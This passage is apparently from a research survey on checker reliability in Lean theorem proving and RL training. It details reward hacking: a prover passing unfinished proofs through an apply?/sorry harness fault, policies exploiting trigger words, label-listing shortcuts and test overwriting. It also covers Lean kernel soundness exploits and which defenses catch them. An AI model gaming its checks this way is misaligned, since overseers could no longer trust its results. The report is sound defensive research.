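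Model graders also affect published measurements of autoformalization. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled and the model CriticLean judged it faithful. The best systems they tested, all openly available models, were correct on 9.8% of statements and 16.7% of definitions (the paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures). The best result was 2.6% on about 700 items that build on the longest chains of earlier definitions.

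The reliability of these numbers depends on how accurately CriticLean judges translations. On 200 translations that people had labeled, it agreed with the labels on about 75% of the statements and 80% of the definitions. On the hardest items, it approved 17.8% of the best model's translations that compiled. If it wrongly approved one unfaithful translation in ten, about half of those approvals would be mistakes. The low scores are good evidence that the task is hard for these models, but the exact percentages partly reflect CriticLean's errors.

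Checking a translation requires a judge, and checking the judge requires labels from people or from another judge, and those labels need checking too. Lean's kernel cannot resolve this, because the disputed question is what an informal sentence means. Feng and colleagues note that developers use similar model-based judgments to filter automatically translated statements for prover training. In such a pipeline, the proof checker may be perfectly reliable while the choice of what to prove depends on a model that makes mistakes.

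### Erdős problems and the intended question

Paul Erdős's problems are a good test of these difficulties because many are short, open and somewhat loosely worded. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle, a prover developed by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 without human help. The formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

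An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a useful warning that the formal statement may not say what was meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that attempts to formalize other Erdős problems revealed a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in problem 480. But the warning only helps if someone is surprised by the proof and investigates. That is likely for a famous open problem and much less likely in a training run with thousands of proofs, where the harness records a reward of 1.

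*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem was worded vaguely on the website that collects Erdős's questions. A first AI-assisted solution settled one version, but it was unclear whether that was the intended one. Further work with GPT-5.2 Pro led to another Aristotle run, which produced a new formal proof on January 6, 2026. People following the problem then considered it solved. Lean had checked the proof, but people had to decide which version of the statement counted as the problem.

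*h1* (2026) also specifies the variant and formal statement to which each of its results applies. Its prover solved eight targets from Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems stated in Lean. For two of them, both conjectures about graphs, the proof came only after someone corrected the formal statement. Another result concerns a variant of Erdős problem 138, not the main question.

These cases explain why mathematicians want to write the final statement themselves or at least review it. Reviewing a statement is also far less work than reviewing a proof. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized two research papers on Erdős problems, working from the papers and a separate file of target statements, and produced about 27,000 lines of Lean for seven main theorems. A reader who trusts the kernel and harness can skip most of those lines and review the seven statements and the definitions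 they use.

A separate target file, like Comparator's trusted file, stops the prover from substituting an easier question, but the people who write and review the target can still make mistakes. The ProofNet theorem restricted to complex spaces came from a collection that experts had prepared, and other experts later corrected it. In a paper about such errors, Ammanamanchi and colleagues misjudged the finite-dimensional exercise and wrote that Mathlib gives 0 as the logarithm of any negative number, when it actually gives the logarithm of the number's absolute value. A second reviewer and a few attempts to prove absurd consequences of the statement would catch some of these mistakes.

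### A faithful statement with a different proof

People sometimes also call a formal proof unfaithful when it proves the right theorem but uses a different argument from the informal proof it accompanies.

In the dice problem, suppose a response uses the earlier argument from three remainders. A model asked to formalize that argument writes the correct claim in Lean and proves it by listing all 36 outcomes. The formal statement is faithful and the kernel rightly accepts the proof, but the model has substituted a sound argument for the one in the response, which is still invalid.

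Feng and colleagues cite recent work on both parts of this problem. One study examines whether formal proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* follow Euclid's arguments, and another examines whether autoformalizers silently repair invalid steps. Such repairs are harmless if the goal is to find out whether the theorem is true, but they create false positives if the goal is to reward valid reasoning in ordinary language, because a faulty argument gets credit for a proof it does not contain.

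A Lean proof can also differ from the paper deliberately and harmlessly. *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 768* (2026) comes with a Lean proof that Aristotle produced under the author's direction. The author audited it and reports that the formal statement matches the paper's main theorem word for word, with no added hypotheses, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. However, where the paper uses an estimate from prime number theory, the Lean proof uses a version with a weaker error bound, which is enough for the argument. Lean has therefore checked the main theorem but not the paper's sharper estimate.

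## Recorded failures in Lean proof checking

Even when a statement is faithful, the software can pass a submission that doesn't prove it. This has happened in several ways, mostly through faults that became known in 2026. Some faults were in the kernel, but the one most closely tied to a trained model was in the harness.

### Unfinished proofs that passed as finished

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, using reinforcement learning guided by Lean's verdicts. In 2025 its developers reported that it had exploited a fault in Lean 4.9.0. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) describes the fault, which involved `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits the current goal. If the search leaves the goal unproved, Lean fills the gap with `sorry`, the placeholder whose axiom can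 prove anything, and normally reports this. Under certain conditions the report did not appear, so the file compiled with no visible sign that the proof was unfinished.

The kernel worked correctly here, since the theorem did follow from the `sorry` axiom, which `#print axioms` would have listed. The harness failed because it checked for compilation errors and reports of `sorry` but didn't check the axioms.

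Bodla and Yang measured how often the model still did this. They ran it in two ways on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, a Lean version of problems from the Putnam competition. In plain sampling, the model wrote complete proofs directly. In tree search, it first proposed intermediate steps and then wrote complete proofs that followed them. The search favored branches where earlier proofs had passed or where the model had rated the steps highly. They checked the proofs with Kimina Lean Server, a tool built for large-scale reinforcement learning and tree search, which compiles each proof and looks for `sorry`. They then listed the axioms behind every proof that passed and removed the proofs that depended on `sorry`.

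| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Removed by the audit | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts added five problems to the apparent total but only one to the real total. The audit also reversed the ranking of two models. The DeepSeek model appeared to have solved 44 problems but had really solved 25. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, using tree search with 128 attempts, solved 36, and none of its proofs depended on `sorry`.

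The researchers never updated the model, so these results show behavior it already had. If DeepSeek's training harness had the same weakness, training would have strengthened that behavior, but an audit of the finished model can't establish whether this happened.

The results show little sign that tree search increased the share of false proofs, though it could do so even without any learning, because it counts a false acceptance as a success and makes more attempts nearby. At 128 attempts, the audit removed 43% of the tree-search solutions and 44% of those from plain sampling. Tree search produced more genuine and false proofs than plain sampling, but in about the same proportion. Bodla and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search either. The counts are small and come from a single run over the benchmark.

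The audit found such proofs from only one of the three provers, the DeepSeek model, and on only one of the four benchmarks. On 200 physics problems, that model wrote the suspicious pattern for only one, and none of those attempts compiled. Bodla and Yang suggest that the model lacked enough knowledge of the physics material to write the surrounding code that the trick requires.

The audit used Lean 4.15.0 and found that the pattern first reported in version 4.9.0 still produced unfinished proofs that passed. Checking which axioms a proof uses catches these proofs in any version, because it doesn't depend on a warning appearing.

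### A contradiction from compiled code

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a different layer. Lean's kernel normally carries out any computation that a proof relies on. The `native_decide` command instead runs a compiled program and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. This is faster, but the proof then depends on the compiler being correct.

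The security company Trail of Bits found that a Lean function for extracting part of a text gave one result under its logical definition and a contradictory one in compiled code. Any statement could be derived from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks beside the invalid proof. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to test a new method of code review.

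The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. As in the `apply?` case, an extra axiom appeared in the list, so a harness that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

### Faults in the kernel

A faulty kernel can accept a proof of a contradiction that uses only the standard axioms, so checking the axiom list won't reveal the error. Carneiro reported one such bug, which was found and fixed through his work on verifying the kernel. In July and August 2026, people using AI models found several more.

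Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to check certain declarations for variables that had never been introduced. Lean's developers fixed this on July 22 in version 4.32.1. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

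Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar had produced the file with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix an hour later, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean.

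The bug occurred when the definition of one new type was nested inside another, which makes the kernel generate an auxiliary type. Arguments that the definition never used could drop out of this auxiliary type before the kernel had checked them, so a malformed argument could go undetected. Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same arguments. An attacker has to write a program that passes the definition directly to the kernel.

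Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That version checked the arguments that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the file exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

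None of this happened in a training run. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a formally verified proof checker. He used the false disproof when he launched a company that relies on Candle, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The developers then reviewed the kernel more broadly. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, list 12 changes to the kernel and related code. Two of these changes, including the fix for the Collatz fault, closed faults that could let a false proof pass Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs.

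Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three further routes to a contradiction. The developers closed all three in Lean 4.33.1, released on August 21:

- Comparisons: the kernel stored the results of earlier equality checks in a way that could make a later result depend on their order. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this fault, and nanoda rejects both.
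- Propositions: some malformed expressions slipped through a test of whether they were propositions. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well. The developers believe that lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, does not have this fault.
- Memory: Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs, counts the references to each object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Kernels that don't use this runtime were unaffected.

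All three bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they matter when checking proofs from untrusted sources, but not when people check their own work. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too.

### What Comparator and independent kernels catch

Comparator checks the statement and the axioms, and it replays the proof through a kernel outside the sandbox. Only a data file listing definitions, statements and proofs leaves the sandbox. The file contains no executable code, so a program hidden in the submission can't reach the kernel.

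The recorded faults differ in which of these defenses would stop them:

| Fault | Layer that failed | Defense that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| `apply?` | Harness | Checking the axioms |
| Text function | Compiler | Checking the axioms |
| Unintroduced variables (fixed in 4.32.1) | Kernel | Replaying the proof in a separate process |
| Unchecked arguments (fixed in 4.32.2) | Kernel | An up-to-date version of nanoda |
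| Order of comparisons | Kernel | nanoda |
| Test for propositions | Kernel | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda at the time |
| Reference counts | Runtime | A kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |

Replaying a proof in a separate process protects against attacks on the process but not against errors in the kernel's rules. In the Collatz case, the malformed definition was part of the exported data, so an unrepaired kernel would accept it again. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.2, the bug was exploitable even with Comparator.

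A second kernel doesn't help if it has the same bug as the first. De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. But a few weeks later, a single false proof based on the fault in the test for propositions passed the same two kernels. lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had copied its treatment of these definitions from the official kernel. Kernels that share a design or code can therefore share errors, even when different people maintain them.

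The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, runs many kernels on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. One of its tests comes from the comparison fault, and nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel all reject its false proof. Such tests keep old bugs from returning unnoticed, but a perfect score is little evidence about unknown bugs. The Arena's page on sonanoda describes it as an experimental kernel not meant for production use, yet it rejected all 49 invalid proofs.

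A much larger test of these defenses came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof has about 17 million lines, more than any person can read. Confidence in the result depends almost entirely on the checking.

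Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and replayed them through Lean's kernel. He found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the statement matched Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another checker, con-leche, in just over three. lean4lean also accepted it after Sutherland raised a computation limit for five files.

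In their joint statement, the two communities also said that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof (summarized in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). Such a formal proof is stronger evidence than agreement among unverified kernels, which might share a bug, but it still depends on its assumptions and on the computer running the checker as intended.

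Lean's kernel uses a library called GMP to calculate with very large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 had bugs that could make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and Lean's official portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August 2026. An independent kernel that doesn't use GMP would catch such errors, but someone would still have to check the trusted statement itself.

### How much these faults matter for training

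Kernel faults are probably a minor problem for training. Only carefully built input triggers the known ones, and the developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. A policy is also unlikely to produce such input by chance, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. If one response in a trillion contained a working kernel exploit, a training run with ten million responses would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one.

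That calculation assumes a policy that isn't looking for bugs. OpenAI's agent built two exploits from a single fault, so some models can now exploit bugs deliberately. Rewarding such a model for whatever Lean accepts could train it to regularly use an exploit it had found only rarely.

Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, describe a $256 bet they made with each other. Max bets that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a supposedly significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed, and Thomas bets against this. For Max to win, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find. Both expect AI systems to keep finding and exploiting bugs in Lean, and they disagree only about whether experts would be fooled for that long.

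Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that there is no reason to expect Lean to be an exception. He adds that OpenAI may have discovered some of the bugs it reported when a model exploited them during training. The Lean 4.34.0 release notes attribute the discovery of Selsam's three bugs to adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search.

Thomas, who reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, replies that exploits are fragile and that experts can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He also notes that programs able to tamper with Lean need distinctive commands, which a text search can often find.

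His argument is persuasive for a famous conjecture, where experts will look closely, but a training run rewards each accepted proof without anyone reading it. The policy can learn an exploit that passes the harness often enough, even if an expert would catch it within 48 hours. Text searches are also less reliable than they seem, since the `apply?` proofs passed one.

Quick repairs also don't help a harness that keeps using an old version of Lean. Research teams often keep the same version so that results stay comparable, and Bodla and Yang's 2026 paper used Lean 4.15.0 with a copy of Mathlib from January 2025. A harness that only compiles a file and looks for `sorry` also runs the submission's code in the same process as the kernel. The 4.32.1 bug posed no new danger to Comparator users, but this kind of harness remains exposed to the blunter attacks that the release notes mention.

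The `apply?` case is the most relevant one for training so far, though it is technically the simplest. The model only had to find a common command that sometimes left a gap in a proof without a warning, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Checking which axioms each proof used would have caught every false proof in Bodla and Yang's audit.

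## Training experiments with faulty checkers

An audit can measure how often a checker errs, but finding out what a policy learns from those errors requires training one. Several groups have therefore trained models using checkers with known faults and measured true accuracy separately. If the reward rises while accuracy falls, the policy has learned to exploit the checker's errors.

### Random errors

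Suppose a checker accepts each wrong answer with probability p and rejects each right answer with probability q, whatever else the response contains. Let r be the true reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

expected reward = p + (1 − p − q) × r

A wrong answer receives an average reward of p, and a right one receives 1 − q. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the p that every response receives and leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − p − q. J, known as Youden's index, is the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

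In the dice problem, two of the eight responses had the right answer. The table compares a perfect checker with one that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones.

| | Perfect checker | p = 0.2, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a right answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Right answer minus mean | +0.75 | +0.525 |
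| Wrong answer minus mean | −0.25 | −0.175 |

Here J is 0.7, so both differences shrink to 70% of their original size. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces them further, to about 63%, because the errors also make the rewards more variable. Gupta and Joshi note that the scaling by J is exact only without that division. Wen and colleagues used the same calculation for valid and invalid reasoning instead of right and wrong answers.

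When J is zero, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, as with a checker that flips a coin or one that accepts everything. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more on average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to predict the course of a whole training run. Let w be the share of responses to a problem that are wrong. In the simplest version of their model, which has one right way to respond and one wrong way,

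rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive while w is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. A small positive J only slows learning, so that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

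To test these predictions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program against a set of tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. Its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, was:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
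| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, so it doesn't establish whether noisy runs eventually reach the same accuracy as clean ones, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. They also trained without the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model. According to their equations, that penalty makes the policy settle at a level that depends on J, so with it random errors would lower the final accuracy too.

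False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, which the formula can explain through σ. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with only false negatives. The paper instead connects the difference with its results for the final stage of training, but those results predict faster progress in the run with only false positives, which did worse.

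### Reversed rewards on whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested a harsher kind of error by reversing the reward for every response to randomly chosen questions. On those questions, wrong answers always earned 1 and right answers always earned 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems.

With no rewards reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. It still peaked at 72.02% when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, but training failed when they were reversed on half. J is 0.2 in the 40% case and 0 in the 50% case, so the theory predicts learning in the first and failure in the second.

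A second experiment makes it doubtful that the policy had learned which answers were right from the 60% of questions with correct rewards. Lv and colleagues listed 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "we know that", and gave a reward of 0.025 for each one that appeared, with a penalty for repetition. They did not check the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as responses became so long that they reached the length limit before giving an answer. Most of the improvement on this test therefore required no information about which answers were right. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to reason in its original training and that the rewards mainly brought out that ability. Part of the rise may also come from learning to put the answer in the required box, since the starting score of 5% is very low for this model.

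The tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. At that error rate J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

They also argue that reversing the rewards of individual responses would slow learning by making rewards sparser but have little effect on final performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks that found the opposite. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups left the best score within 2 points of clean training.

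### Wrong answers in the key

Unlike a random error, a mistake in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment with such mistakes on a set of 2,048 training problems. For each problem they wanted to corrupt, the researchers drew 96 responses from the model and replaced the true answer with the most common wrong answer among them. The model could therefore earn the reward by repeating a mistake it already tended to make.

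Qwen models did well on new problems even when nearly all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had fitted the wrong answers.

Wrong answer keys still reduce Qwen's accuracy. Another study, by Gupta and Joshi, used a model's own mistakes as the wrong labels. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A method for adjusting the training update to account for false negatives did not help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

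Scores on new problems show little about whether a policy would give the true answer or the answer key's wrong one on a training problem. Unrelated wrong answers share no rule that the policy could apply elsewhere, so mostly its general way of working carries over. A better test would use an answer key with one consistent mistake, such as treating all cases as equally likely in every probability problem. The policy could apply that mistake to new problems, so its answers there would show whether it had learned it.

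### Errors that the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted checker errors that depended on what the response contained. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. A program can check such answers perfectly, so the researchers could record the true reward at every step while training the policy on a faulty one. They generated new problems throughout training so the policy could not memorize answers.

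The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Each run had 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 problems per step. The researchers describe three results of a faulty checker:

- Delay: true accuracy rises more slowly than with a perfect checker but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: true accuracy rises and then levels off well below what a perfect checker would give.
- Collapse: true accuracy falls during training, usually to a very low level.

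The table gives the accuracy of the trained Qwen model on 500 new problems. The starting model scored 20.6% under the sampling settings used in training.

| Planted error | Final accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | Delay |
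| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | Collapse |

OLMo followed the same pattern, although it reached 80.0% when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random, compared with 93.5% with a perfect checker. The pattern also held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

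In one experiment, models got around a checker's false negatives by changing how they wrote. The checker rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, so it initially rejected nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the detector to misclassify its responses. Both then improved at arithmetic, because the reward still required a right answer.

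With either trigger word, a response could earn the reward without a right answer. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then worked through the problem as usual. Soon nearly every response earned 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. The policy could still do the arithmetic: at least one of 16 attempts was right on 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

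When "python" was the trigger, the policy wrote code for the calculation, which nothing ran, and then made up its output. In the paper's example, the response gives −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637. The policy had learned the whole style of response in which "python" usually appears, and that style produced wrong answers.

### Why J does not predict these results

J counts all wrong responses equally, but a policy can learn to produce the particular kind that the checker accepts. In an invented example, 5 of 100 responses contain "python", and all five are wrong. Of the other 95, 19 are right. The checker accepts the five "python" responses and judges the rest correctly. It therefore accepts 5 of the 81 wrong responses, so the false positive rate p is about 6%, the false negative rate q is 0, and J, which is 1 − p − q, is about 0.94. Under the theory for random errors, training should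 go almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Responses containing "python" always receive a reward of 1, while ordinary ones average 0.2. The policy can
 easily add a word to any response, but it must learn the arithmetic before it can reliably produce right answers. As the word spreads, more of the wrong responses contain it, and J falls toward zero. J never becomes negative, because this checker never rejects a right answer, so the theory never predicts a decline in accuracy, even with J updated throughout training. Yet accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%.

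A checker with a lower error rate can do more damage to training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the policy toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

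Conditional advantage, a measure introduced to predict the effect of a trigger, is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have received from a perfect checker. In the group of eight dice responses, two were right, with an advantage of +1.73 each, and six were wrong, with −0.58 each. A phrase that appeared in one right and one wrong response would have a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appeared only in wrong responses would have −0.58.

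The researchers then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

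Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau. "Reason step by" was common and associated with wrong answers, and the policy ended up repeating the instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but only half as common. The policy never exploited it, and the phrase disappeared as the arithmetic improved.

A trigger can also go unused because it doesn't work often enough. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. More likely, "python" responses earned an average reward of about 0.5, so ordinary solutions earned more once the policy was right over half the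 time. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered after about 100 steps.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to reduce a plateau to a delay in learning, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases, the policy kept writing the trigger and also learned to give right answers. These responses satisfied both checkers, so the improved accuracy did not show that the policy had stopped using the trigger.

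Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of errors like these as the largest gap in the field. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) addresses part of this gap by deriving when training increases the checker's reward while reducing correctness. It also proposes a correction based on auditing some of the policy's responses. The correction reduced reward hacking and improved correctness in contextual bandits, which are simplified decision problems where each choice earns an immediate reward.

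### Faults that nobody planted

Policies have also found faults that were already in a checker. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied tasks in which a model is given labeled examples and must state the logical rule behind them. The examples might be trains going east or west, and the rule might be that trains with red cars go east. The checker applied the model's output to the same trains and tested only whether it gave the correct labels.

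Models trained by RLVR often stopped producing rules and listed the labels instead, in effect writing that the first train goes east, the second goes west, and so on. Such a list passes the check and every statement in it is true, but it doesn't answer the question. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcut by testing the same output on a logically equivalent version of the task. Renaming the trains, for instance, breaks an answer that lists them by name but not a rule about red cars. When they then trained models with each kind of check, the label check produced the shortcut and the stricter check eliminated it, which is good evidence that the checker caused the behavior. With the label check, the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points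 out of 10.

Process reward models, which score a solution step by step, have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, who used GRPO to train a policy against one of these models. When they rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. This suggests that much of the gain depended on wording, although some of the loss could have come from rephrasing that made sound arguments less clear. The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better mathematics, since a rephrased error can still receive a high score.

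Other policies learned much cruder tricks. In the run by Huang and colleagues, the policy submitted answers with no mathematical content. Gupta and Joshi report a run against a model grader in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on MATH problems, each with a different random seed, collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Chance may partly determine whether a policy finds an exploit, so a single run without an exploit is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

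Natural false positives do not always grow into an exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the starting model's programs that more thorough tests rejected, but inspection found only about half of these programs to be wrong. Training with the original tests raised the reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. The share of reward from false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

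A likely reason is that these errors have little in common. A missing test for an empty list lets one mistake through on one problem, and repeating that mistake elsewhere usually earns no reward, whereas "Python" and "Thought Process:" worked on every problem.

### The pattern across studies and its limits

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy cannot trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or do little damage, while those it can trigger lead to a plateau or collapse.

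A policy's habits before reinforcement learning affect whether it finds a checker's fault. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in the arithmetic experiment, so the fault had no effect on it. A policy can also pick up habits from another model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could cheat by overwriting the program that tested its work. The researchers first trained six models to imitate example solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated this way. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

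This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and grader. Qwen2.5-Math may have seen some benchmark problems before, which makes its gains on them hard to interpret.

The best-controlled experiments are also the most artificial. Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers in advance and used a task that a program can grade perfectly. Real checkers may have several faults at once, and their errors may depend on the problem as well as the response. A more capable model might find subtler exploits, or it might rely on exploits less because it can get the reward by solving the problems. Experiments on small models can't show which effect is stronger.

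### How far the results apply to Lean

Gupta and Joshi's table of training results under faulty checkers covers 16 studies, none of which used a proof checker. Egashira and colleagues name formal reasoning as one area in which to test their findings next. Gupta and Joshi's survey does include a method that used Lean during training. It translated the policy's most common answer into a formal statement and required a proof. The answers it accepted were right 84.5% of the time. For one model, training with this method worked almost as well as training with the true answers, averaging 35.40 over nine benchmarks compared with 35.56. But the checker had no planted fault, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy would do with one.

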